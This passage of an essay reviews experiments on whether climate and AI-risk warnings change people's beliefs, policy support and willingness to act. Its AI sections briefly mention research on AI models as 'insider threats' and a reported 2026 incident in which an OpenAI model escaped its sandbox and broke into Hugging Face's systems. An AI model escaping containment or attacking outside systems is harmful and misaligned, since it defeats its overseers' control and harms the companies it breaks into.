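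The tree result is harder to interpret because it may reflect helplessness or impatience. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of climate change may have made planting a few trees seem futile. But the exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have wanted to finish the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the exercises increased planting, but the doom message did not. About half of the control group planted all eight trees, which left less room for any message to increase planting.

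Even if the doom message made tree planting seem futile, people may not have given up on the climate. Someone who learns how large the problem is might reasonably conclude that eight trees will not solve it and that she should support a carbon tax instead. The trial did not offer participants any political action, so it cannot show whether the message discouraged that too.

### Seventeen messages about acting together

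Several of the same researchers then ran a trial that did offer political action. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) invited experts to propose messages for *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* and chose 16 of the 60 they received. They added the letter to a child from the earlier trial as a benchmark and tested the 17 messages on 31,324 people in the United States. Each exercise took about five minutes. The control group watched a video on tying knots.

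The table shows the most effective message for each kind of outcome. The gains are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | What participants could do | Most effective message | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising public awareness | Join a newsletter, share a video, promise to talk about the climate or march | Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | 10 points |
| Political | Sign a petition, write to a representative, promise to back climate-friendly candidates | Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | 6 points |
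| Financial | Give away part of a $10 bonus, promise to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels | Keeping America's nature pure and sacred | 6 points |
| Personal habits | Promise to fly less and eat less beef | Correcting mistaken beliefs about what climate change costs households | 6 points |

The message on collective efficacy and emotional benefits was the most consistently effective. It told people about successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's part in getting climate policies into the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American spending law of 2022. It also said that taking part could make them happier and bring them closer to others, and asked them to write about such experiences. Further experiments suggested that neither part of the message worked as well alone. The combined message increased awareness-raising by 0.30 standard deviations and political action by 0.16. Stanford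 University's *How to motivate collective action on climate* reports these gains as 30% and nearly 14%, apparently relative to the control group's scores.

Many of these points came from promises, which are a poor guide to action. In the control group, 65% committed to attending climate marches, but only 19% said they had signed the petition in front of them. The European surveys that Klandermans cites found far fewer people who had taken part in a demonstration.

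Goldwert and colleagues therefore looked separately at two actions people took. One was writing a letter to their political representative, which the researchers delivered. In the control group, 41% wrote one. The message that increased letter-writing most described protecting the environment as patriotic. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would bring the share to about 47%. The other action was splitting the $10 bonus between themselves and an environmental organisation. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out the choices of 100 people picked at random. The message about purity increased the average gift by about 70 cents.

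This is some of the best evidence that a short message can get people to write to a politician, but the conditions were favourable. Participants had just read or watched something about the climate, and they could write the letter without leaving the survey. A campaigner has to persuade people to find the address themselves. The researchers contacted everyone again two weeks later and detected no lasting effects, but only about a quarter replied, too few to show whether the effects had disappeared or only weakened.

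The effects also differed by political party. Most messages had limited effects on Republicans, although the one about purity increased their financial support by 7 points. Among Democrats, the message about collective efficacy was again the most effective for public awareness and political action.

### What the trial says about fear and guilt

One of the 17 messages combined fear with a remedy, as theories of fear appeals recommend. It described rising seas, stronger hurricanes and droughts that would hurt children, the old and the poor most, and presented possible solutions. It was less effective than the message about collective efficacy and emotional benefits. In The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), Vlasceanu said she had long assumed "that you would need to scare people into action", but that this "doesn't work"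 for collective action.

Her conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The frightening message differed from the successful one in its examples, appeal to injustice and writing exercise, as well as its emotional tone. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers would have to give two groups the same message about successful campaigns and add a frightening description of the danger for only one group.

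Another of the 17 messages suggests that people can respond well to bad news. It corrected mistaken beliefs about how climate change affects prices, health care and jobs, then asked people to write about the problem that would disrupt their own lives most and how they might get involved. It was among the best messages for collective action as well as the best for personal habits. It connected the threat to people's own lives and gave them something to do with others, which a general description of catastrophe does not do.

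An appeal to guilt, which stressed Americans' shared responsibility for past emissions, did worse and had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes. The philosophers who argue that people share responsibility for a harmful system may be right, but a reader who accepts the argument may still do nothing. The message was mainly about past emissions, so the result may not apply to an appeal to forward-looking responsibility.

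The trial also tested messages from both sides of the dispute about individual action. One said that BP's promotion of the carbon footprint had shifted attention from big polluters to ordinary people, and urged them to organise instead. Another said that individual actions such as voting, boycotting and eating less meat can add up to social change. Goldwert and colleagues list both among the better-performing messages, so people seem able to respond to either account of how change happens, provided it gives them a part in it.

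Information about private conduct alone seems less useful. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) reports a separate trial of 17 messages on 7,624 people. Dablander and colleagues criticised this trial for treating intentions as action. Even with intentions counted as action, telling people about their own carbon footprints did not change their behaviour. The messages that most increased people's sharing of news articles stressed why the subject would matter to people they knew.

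### Does climate anxiety lead to action?

Experiments on messages last a few minutes, but some young people have worried about the climate for years. In 2021 Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and the United States. *Hope and Fear* reports that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% said the future was frightening and 39% were hesitant to have children. About 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

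According to *Children's Coping in Disasters*, nearly two-thirds of respondents believed that their governments had failed to protect them. *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action* notes that those who thought government action was inadequate tended to be more distressed, and that distress was associated with feeling betrayed. A single survey cannot explain these links. Government inaction may make people anxious, or anxious people may judge their governments more harshly. If inaction does cause anxiety, advice on coping treats only part of the problem.

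People can be very worried about a problem and still think they have little influence over it. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, 91% of young people were worried about the effects of climate change, and 71.5% did not believe that their actions were making a difference. "Powerless" was one of the feelings they reported most strongly, ahead of "scared" and "hopeless". They may be right that their own actions achieve little.

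It is less clear whether anxious people act or withdraw. Intense anxiety sometimes leads to an inability to act, which researchers call *eco-paralysis*. But *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* cites a growing number of studies in which anxiety was associated with more engagement, and suggests that anxiety is most useful when people also have hope and ways of coping. Similarly, in the interviews in *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change*, young people who saw themselves as activists seemed more likely to describe symptoms of anxiety. Several traced these symptoms to suddenly realizing how serious the problem was.

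These results do not show that anxiety causes activism. Activism might instead make people anxious by exposing them to more bad news, or a strong interest in the subject might cause both. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* also found that researchers define climate anxiety, worry and distress inconsistently, so one study may measure ordinary concern while another measures something close to illness.

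In *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents*, young participants in the Galápagos Islands frequently made fatalistic remarks and spoke of frustration and helplessness. Such reactions were rare among adolescents and young adults in a 2009 Swedish survey. The contrast could reflect the very different locations or the 13 years between the survey and the interviews.

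In both the nuclear and climate studies, activists were often more worried than other people, but the nuclear activists were also less hopeless and more confident that citizens could change policy. Campaigners who want more people to become like them should therefore try to build people's confidence at least as much as they try to keep them calm.

### Can hope make people complacent?

Hopeful messages do not always help. In an experiment Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding published in 2016, people read either optimistic or pessimistic news about progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic news made climate change seem less of a risk and reduced people's distress, but it did not make them feel more effective, and it motivated them less than the pessimistic news did.

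The successful message about collective efficacy was also optimistic, but it offered a different kind of hope from the news about emissions. That news gave people a reason to think that the problem was already getting smaller, whoever was responsible, which reduces the need to act. The efficacy message, which was about the Sunrise Movement, made acting seem worthwhile because it gave people a reason to think that the problem would get smaller if people like them took part.

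Some people had the first kind of hope about nuclear war, which gave them no reason to take political action. In the survey that identified altruistic fatalists, researchers also described "romanticists", who trusted human goodness to prevent a war and gave the subject little thought. In the early 1950s, 68% of Americans believed that their military would either protect them completely from an atomic attack or at least prevent heavy damage.

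Showing people a good future may not be enough either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents descriptions of two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some parents read a factual report, and others read an AI-generated letter that seemed to be from a stranger in 2050 or from their own child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to charity, and they made the good future seem less likely. In the 63-country trial, by contrast, writing a letter to a child increased policy support. This may be because people had to think about their own actions to write the letter, while the parents only had to read.

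### How AI differs

Anti-nuclear activists had unusually concrete images of what they feared, such as burning buildings and people screaming, which they could draw from Hiroshima. No comparable AI disaster has happened. Climate campaigners can ask people to write about a flood or wildfire they have lived through, as one of the 17 messages did. Campaigners against AI could do the same with a lost job or a faked video, but not with extinction, which people can only imagine.

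Experts also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, with some regarding it as likely and others dismissing it. By contrast, nobody doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, and the participants in the 63-country trial overwhelmingly believed in climate change. The doom message in that trial reduced policy support among people who were unsure about climate change, and warnings about AI may reach many more people who are unsure of the risk. Even if people agreed on the odds, they would not necessarily act. In the 1980s ordinary Americans put the chance of nuclear war at between a third and a half, and most of them did nothing.

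Unlike warnings about nuclear war and climate change, many warnings about AI come from the companies developing the technology. Some nuclear physicists campaigned against the bomb, but they were not selling it, and oil companies spent years playing down the danger from their products. A warning from an AI executive may be more convincing because it seems to go against his interests, or less convincing because it makes his product sound powerful. It may also affect how much influence people think they have. Some will conclude that they know which companies to pressure, and others that nobody can stop AI development if the people in charge of it cannot.

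## Do warnings about AI convince people or make them turn away?

Short warnings about AI generally make people rate the danger as greater, at least immediately afterward. Their effect on what people want governments to do is less consistent, and researchers have hardly tested whether such warnings leave people feeling helpless.

### Belief in the danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risk, describes one of the first studies of such warnings in its *Paper Summary*. Alexia Georgiadis, who published the study in 2023, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people a news article or video about the danger from AI, such as a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's fears. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

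Everyone in the study saw a warning, so there is no comparison group to show how answers would have changed without one. People who answer the same question before and after a video about extinction can also guess which way the researcher expects their answers to move.

A survey at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026 produced a more striking figure with the same weakness. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction, or something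 similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50% to 70%.

The change was smaller than those two numbers suggest. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which counts as a 20-point jump. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The audience had also chosen to attend and was already unusually worried. Its median before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 when asked a similar question. Another forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk did not impress them.

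The survey is more useful for showing who changed their minds. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is plausible because newcomers learn something from the argument, while experts have probably already heard it and the replies to it.

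An earlier experiment did have a control group. For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, three of which each read a different article on AI risk. All three articles explained that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it got out of control. The fear article described only the dangers, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

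The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the fear article rated the existential risk at 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. If the article had driven many readers into denial, more of them should have chosen 1.

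Readers found the fear article less credible, which limited its effect. In Witte's model, scoffing at a frightening message is a way of controlling fear. But readers may simply have noticed that the article was one-sided, which they could do without being afraid.

Roniger asks readers to treat her results with caution because it was her first study of this kind, she tested many things without firm hypotheses, and she had trouble choosing her statistical methods. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory added that each emotion had only one article, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. One such difference is that the hope article told readers what people were doing about the problem, so the comparison is partly between hearing about a danger alone and hearing about it along with a remedy.

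### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings worry less about despair than about a speculative catastrophe drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 to test whether this happens. They recruited 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

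Some participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential threats from AI. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

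The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the last column is adjusted for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
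| Whether AI could cause a catastrophe | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| Whether AI could cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| How likely present harms are | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| How significant present harms would be | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
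| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven figures for present harms are positive, whereas they would be negative if talk of catastrophe distracted people from those harms. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which only just missed the threshold. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger. But that experiment had no British participants, so the headlines may still have had this effect in Britain.

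In all the groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though catastrophe covered threats to humanity's existence and present harms covered problems such as bias and misinformation. Perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded serious, or did not take the catastrophe literally.

Warnings could still distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that Hoes and Gilardi studied individuals, which leaves open how warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. A reader can worry about two things at once, but an agency with twenty inspectors has to decide where to send them.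 In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

People can feel helpless without being distracted. Suppose a bank clerk reads the existential headlines, becomes more worried about extinction, stays just as worried about her job, and concludes that she can do nothing about either. In this experiment she would count as evidence against distraction, but she would also be exactly the kind of person critics of alarm have in mind. To identify her, researchers would have to ask what she thinks she or anyone else could do. The second experiment included questions about support for AI policies, the perceived power of AI and feelings towards it, but the article concentrates on the ratings of harm.

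### Support for regulation

Roniger also asked about two policies. One was a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three groups that read an article supported the agency more than the control group did. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. People who felt more fear were more likely to favour the agency. The hope article produced less fear, but it seems to have made up for this partly because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work.

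That last result fits the research on fear appeals, where frightening messages are more effective when people are also told that a remedy works. The result is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because Roniger assigned the articles at random but could not assign people's beliefs. People who already liked regulation may have been more willing to say that it works.

The other policy was a six-month pause on some AI development. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for it, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive. This makes sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure, since a reader who has just learned about promising safety research has some reason to let that research continue and may see less need for a pause. If Roniger's results hold up, campaigners for a pause might need different articles from campaigners for a regulator.

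Political scientists who study automation have found it harder to change people's views on policy. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested whether people want more done about a danger when it seems closer. In March 2024 they gave 2,440 American adults either no forecast or a short text in which experts predicted that AI would replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the version of the text.

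Forecasts with earlier dates for mass automation did not generally make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of any of the policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs. The researchers suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a claim that mass automation was two years away.

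In three earlier experiments, Zhang similarly found that making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it (*no rage against machines*, Berkman Klein Center, 2019).

These results seem to conflict with Roniger's, perhaps because the studies asked about different remedies. An agency that checks AI systems before release targets the danger her articles described, and most people can support it without expecting to pay for it. A basic income compensates people for automation without stopping it, and it costs a great deal. Americans also had long-settled opinions about welfare, but probably few had one about an AI regulator. The content of the texts may matter too, since the hope article described ways to reduce the risk, while Menon and Zhang's forecasts were about the threat.

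To persuade, a warning may also need to concern the reader personally. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their own occupation were to lose their jobs, which changed how much tax and government support they wanted. A bookkeeper who is told the odds for bookkeepers learns about her own exposure, but if she is given a date for "transformative AI", she has to work out whether it applies to her. Health messages also changed behaviour more reliably when they stressed the audience's exposure. Extinction would affect everyone, so a campaigner cannot make that warning more personal by naming an occupation.

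People can also support a policy without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on existential risk have not moved people to sustained action.

### Confidence that anything would help

A newer experiment found that a warning can weaken people's confidence in a remedy. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views. They found that it made little difference. To check that reading could change people's views at all, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages, with excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and research by Anthropic on AI models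 as possible "insider threats". Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans read this packet and passed a comprehension test.

The table compares the change in their answers with the changes in the four groups that read neutral explanations of AI. All figures are in points on five-point scales.

| Belief | Doomsday packet | Neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
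| Testing can make AI safer | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The questions about losing control changed after the reading, so the fall in the last row doesn't show that the warning reassured people. Before reading, participants considered fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they considered stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read the Doomsday packet, so they probably ended up more worried than they would have been after a neutral text. The questions about testing also changed. The neutral groups' confidence rose by nearly 0.2 on average, so the warning may have lowered confidence in testing by about half a point.

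Belief that testing works is a form of response efficacy. People who lose it might decide that nothing will work, or they might decide that testing is too weak and want a law. Hou and colleagues did not ask about laws or a pause, so their results fit either possibility. Lower confidence may also be more accurate, because a test can miss a fault that appears only later. If a warning covered both the limits of testing and what might work better, readers could lose confidence in testing but gain confidence in another remedy.

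The Doomsday packet did not seem to change whom people hold responsible. Participants read about harms ranging from a customer turning up at a closed restaurant to false health advice spreading in an emergency, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was. They ranked the user and the developer much the same after reading the packet as before. But in every case someone had misused the AI or relied on its output, and people might assign responsibility differently if an AI system escaped human control.

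None of these experiments settles whether warnings make people feel helpless. Roniger asked whether regulation would work and Hou and colleagues asked whether testing would, but people can trust institutions to do both and still feel helpless themselves. In the Harvard survey, a high estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily indicate fatalism, because respondents had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely without outside interference. Someone who answered 95% might still expect governments to interfere and everything to turn out well. Afterwards, 85% of the audience strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, up from 73%, and people who think the outcome is already settled have little reason to say that.

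The experiments are also poorly suited to detecting people who turn away. Someone who finds a headline unbearable can normally scroll past it, but these participants had agreed to take part, and in Hou and colleagues' study they received $16.50 for reading to the end. Only three of the 100 people who received the Doomsday packet failed the comprehension test, a lower share than in any of the neutral groups. The comparison is rough because the articles and test questions differed between packets, but there is no sign in it that frightened readers stopped paying attention.

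Readers of Georgiadis's study argued about whether it had measured the right thing. One did not want success to mean that more people "have a new nightmare to stress them out". A member of the Observatory replied that people have a right to know, and that nobody he knew wished they had never heard of climate change. That is a good argument for telling people the truth. He also said he had not heard of anyone becoming very stressed by the group's material, but this is poor evidence about how people feel, since those who switch off a video and try to forget it rarely write to its makers.

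### How long the effects last

All of these studies recorded people's views straight after the warning, so none shows whether the effects last. The Existential Risk Observatory says about half of such effects persisted in earlier research. If that were true of Georgiadis's participants, their average estimate would have settled at about 17%. Even this might be optimistic, since the effect of *The Day After* on people's thoughts faded after several weeks.

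A single exposure is also an unrealistic test, because people hear about AI from colleagues, employers and advertisements as well as campaigners, and some will meet a confident rebuttal the next day. In the Harvard survey, people who already knew the arguments changed their views least, which suggests that repetition could bring diminishing gains. But people may take a warning more seriously when they hear it from several sources they trust than when they read it in a stranger's article for a paid survey.

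### After the incidents of 2026

The experiments also took place before the summer of 2026, when the public learned that an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about AI escaping human control only as a possibility. Menon and Zhang's three dates for mass job losses included 2026.

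It is hard to predict how the same experiments would turn out now. Readers seem to have discounted both Roniger's fear article and the forecasts of imminent job losses because they found them hard to believe. A real incident might remove some of that doubt, so warnings could have larger effects on belief and perhaps on policy. The effects could equally be smaller, because people in the control group would have read the news too, leaving less for an article to add. An incident that convinces people that the companies' own precautions do not work might also lower their confidence in remedies, as the Doomsday packet did.

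The only message test since then was small. *AI message testing August 2026*, by the consultancy Engagious, describes dial tests, in which people in a focus group turn a dial to show how they react to each part of a message. Engagious ran the tests in late July and August with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The message that appealed to all four groups argued for safety guardrails. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face attack, and ended with the possibility that humans would use AI to cause a catastrophe.

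The experiments give some support to that order. It starts with harms that people already consider likely, which may make the rest easier to believe, and it presents guardrails as a remedy. But focus groups have no control group, and a dial records how people react to a sentence as they hear it. Engagious has found a message that people with opposing politics like. Researchers would still need a randomised experiment to learn whether it changes their minds about the danger, the remedy or their own part in it.

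## Which warnings about AI make people willing to act?

In poll after poll, most people say they worry about AI and want stricter rules, but few have joined a campaign or put pressure on a politician. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, calls this a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its appeal on Manifund for money to study the problem. Three large studies help show which warnings might narrow the gap, although they mostly measured what people said they would do.

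### Picking the best and worst of four messages

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

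The study used *best-worst scaling*, also known as MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 screens, each with four of the messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling message on each. Suppose a screen shows messages about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and someone picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. From those two choices, we learn five of the six possible comparisons. Jobs ranks above the other three, and children and inequality both rank above extinction. We don't know how that person would rank children against inequality.

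The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. In this study each message would have appeared about 3,500 times. A message picked as best 1,400 times and as worst 700 times would score +0.2.

Best-worst scaling avoids the common problem of people rating everything highly, but it shows only how messages compare with each other. Every "best" comes with a "worst", so the scores average zero and some theme has to come last, however persuasive it is. A person who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages could make the same choices as a person who never signs anything.

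Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked the theme as best and worst about equally often. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can lower a theme's score considerably.

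The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

### Do people avoid thinking about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues use *terror management theory* to partly explain why warnings about extinction performed poorly. According to this theory, people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, for instance by dismissing the message or holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then catch people's attention but drive most of them away. The team adds that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of very rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, and that they engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

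The message test did not check any of these explanations, which come from earlier research on other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care. The best-worst exercise did not measure thoughts of death, and it could not distinguish whether readers chose a message as "least compelling" because they were terrified, unconvinced or bored.

Some of the team's evidence fits poorly with the explanation about death. Weapons of mass destruction also kill many people, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. In focus groups, participants kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Online searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the press covered suicides linked to AI in August 2025, then rose. People can evidently think about death when it concerns a child whose story they know. This fits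 better with the idea that people engage with dangers they can relate to their own lives.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by warning some people that AI will kill everyone, and others that humans will survive but permanently lose control of their future. Both warnings describe existential risks that are remote from everyday life. If the main obstacle is that people avoid thinking about death, the second warning should make them much more willing to act than the first.

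Few people acted after *The Day After* was broadcast, so the film had less success than Trippenbach and colleagues suppose. They count it as a film that mobilised the public against a mortal danger, and suggest it worked because millions of people still remembered the Second World War.

### A British trial of eleven harms

Social Change Lab ran an experiment with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It registered its plans in advance, randomly assigned people to read about different harms from AI, and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong forum post by a technology founder, gives some of the results as index scores. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100, while job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

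The index seems to give the most effective harm a score of 100 and place the others relative to it, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. A wide gap on the index could represent a small difference in the number of people willing to act. If Social Change Lab divided its sample evenly, only about 300 people read about each harm. In a group of that size, a result of 50% has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so harms with similar scores might rank differently in a repeat trial.

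By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing counts as action, the top rung of the ladder, but the figure covers the whole sample, so we can't tell from it which harms led people to sign.

According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that are happening now and on harms to others, especially people they feel responsible for. The finding about anger is consistent with Klandermans's work on protest and with the surveys of anti-nuclear activists. It does not prove that making people angry would make them act, since people who already care about AI may be more likely both to get angry and to act.

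The post may be unreliable on other people's research. According to the post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. The trial's main results are better supported, because other forum accounts also report that warnings about extinction moved people least and that warnings about job loss did poorly.

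### Why jobs did well in one study and badly in the other

British participants raised job loss first without prompting, but it was one of the weakest warnings at getting them to act. Among Americans five months earlier, jobs had been the strongest theme.

Many people in Britain are worried about AI, so a lack of worry cannot explain any reluctance to act. In a King's College London survey, reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and 57% expected widespread unemployment. More than half supported funding retraining through a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

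The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compared messages about jobs with different alternatives. Messages about the environment came top in Britain, but the American test didn't include any. In both studies, messages about jobs ranked well above those about extinction.

They also asked for different judgements. The Americans compared messages side by side, while the British read about a harm and then said what they were willing to do. A warehouse worker might pick the message about jobs as the most compelling of four because it concerns her own job, without intending to contact anybody. The Seismic focus groups suggest that this is common. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, because they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

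This may be why harm to others predicted action in Britain. A worker who fears for her own job can take a course, a private precaution like wearing sunscreen. She can't take a similar precaution against a chatbot that harms other people's children, so to address that harm, she has to ask a company or a government to change.

Both rankings probably also depend on the news. Trippenbach and colleagues think that inflation and the cost of living made Americans more receptive to messages about jobs. During the British trial, anger about child safety surged in people's written answers in the peak week of the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people were using to make fake nude images.

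*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that real behaviour confirms the British result. The campaign group PauseAI, which warns of extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. These numbers are hard to compare because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes much of a day. Some of the London protesters also came for reasons other than extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI organised the event with another group, and that the protesters' concerns included labour, art and democracy.

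The Pennsylvania petition also offered people a remedy that might work, an advantage that has little to do with how campaigners describe AI. People in a small town can find out who decides on a planning application, and they have good reason to think that 1,800 names will worry those officials. Campaigners trying to prevent extinction cannot offer supporters anything so direct, and writing leaflets about jobs instead would not change that.

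### Saying you would sign, and signing

In October and early November 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and gave them the chance to sign a real petition. Their discussion paper, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), has not been peer reviewed.

Some participants first read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, while a control group read none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. In each statement, the politician promised policies to match, so the pessimistic one paired a warning with a remedy, protection for workers. That statement did not mention extinction. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly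 before they could continue.

The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether participants would sign one of three petitions that echoed the three statements. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition | Petition that lost most support |
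|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | The pessimistic one |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | The optimistic one |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change | None significantly |

The paper's title and abstract suggest that political talk about AI in general makes people less likely to act. In the introduction, Battiston and colleagues attribute this effect more precisely to "non-pessimistic" statements. The results support this version, since the warning did not put people off signing.

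The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that politicians should act, but it did not persuade more people that they should act themselves. Nearly 43% of the whole sample were willing to sign, slightly below the control group's 45%, so the statement cannot have raised willingness by much, if at all.

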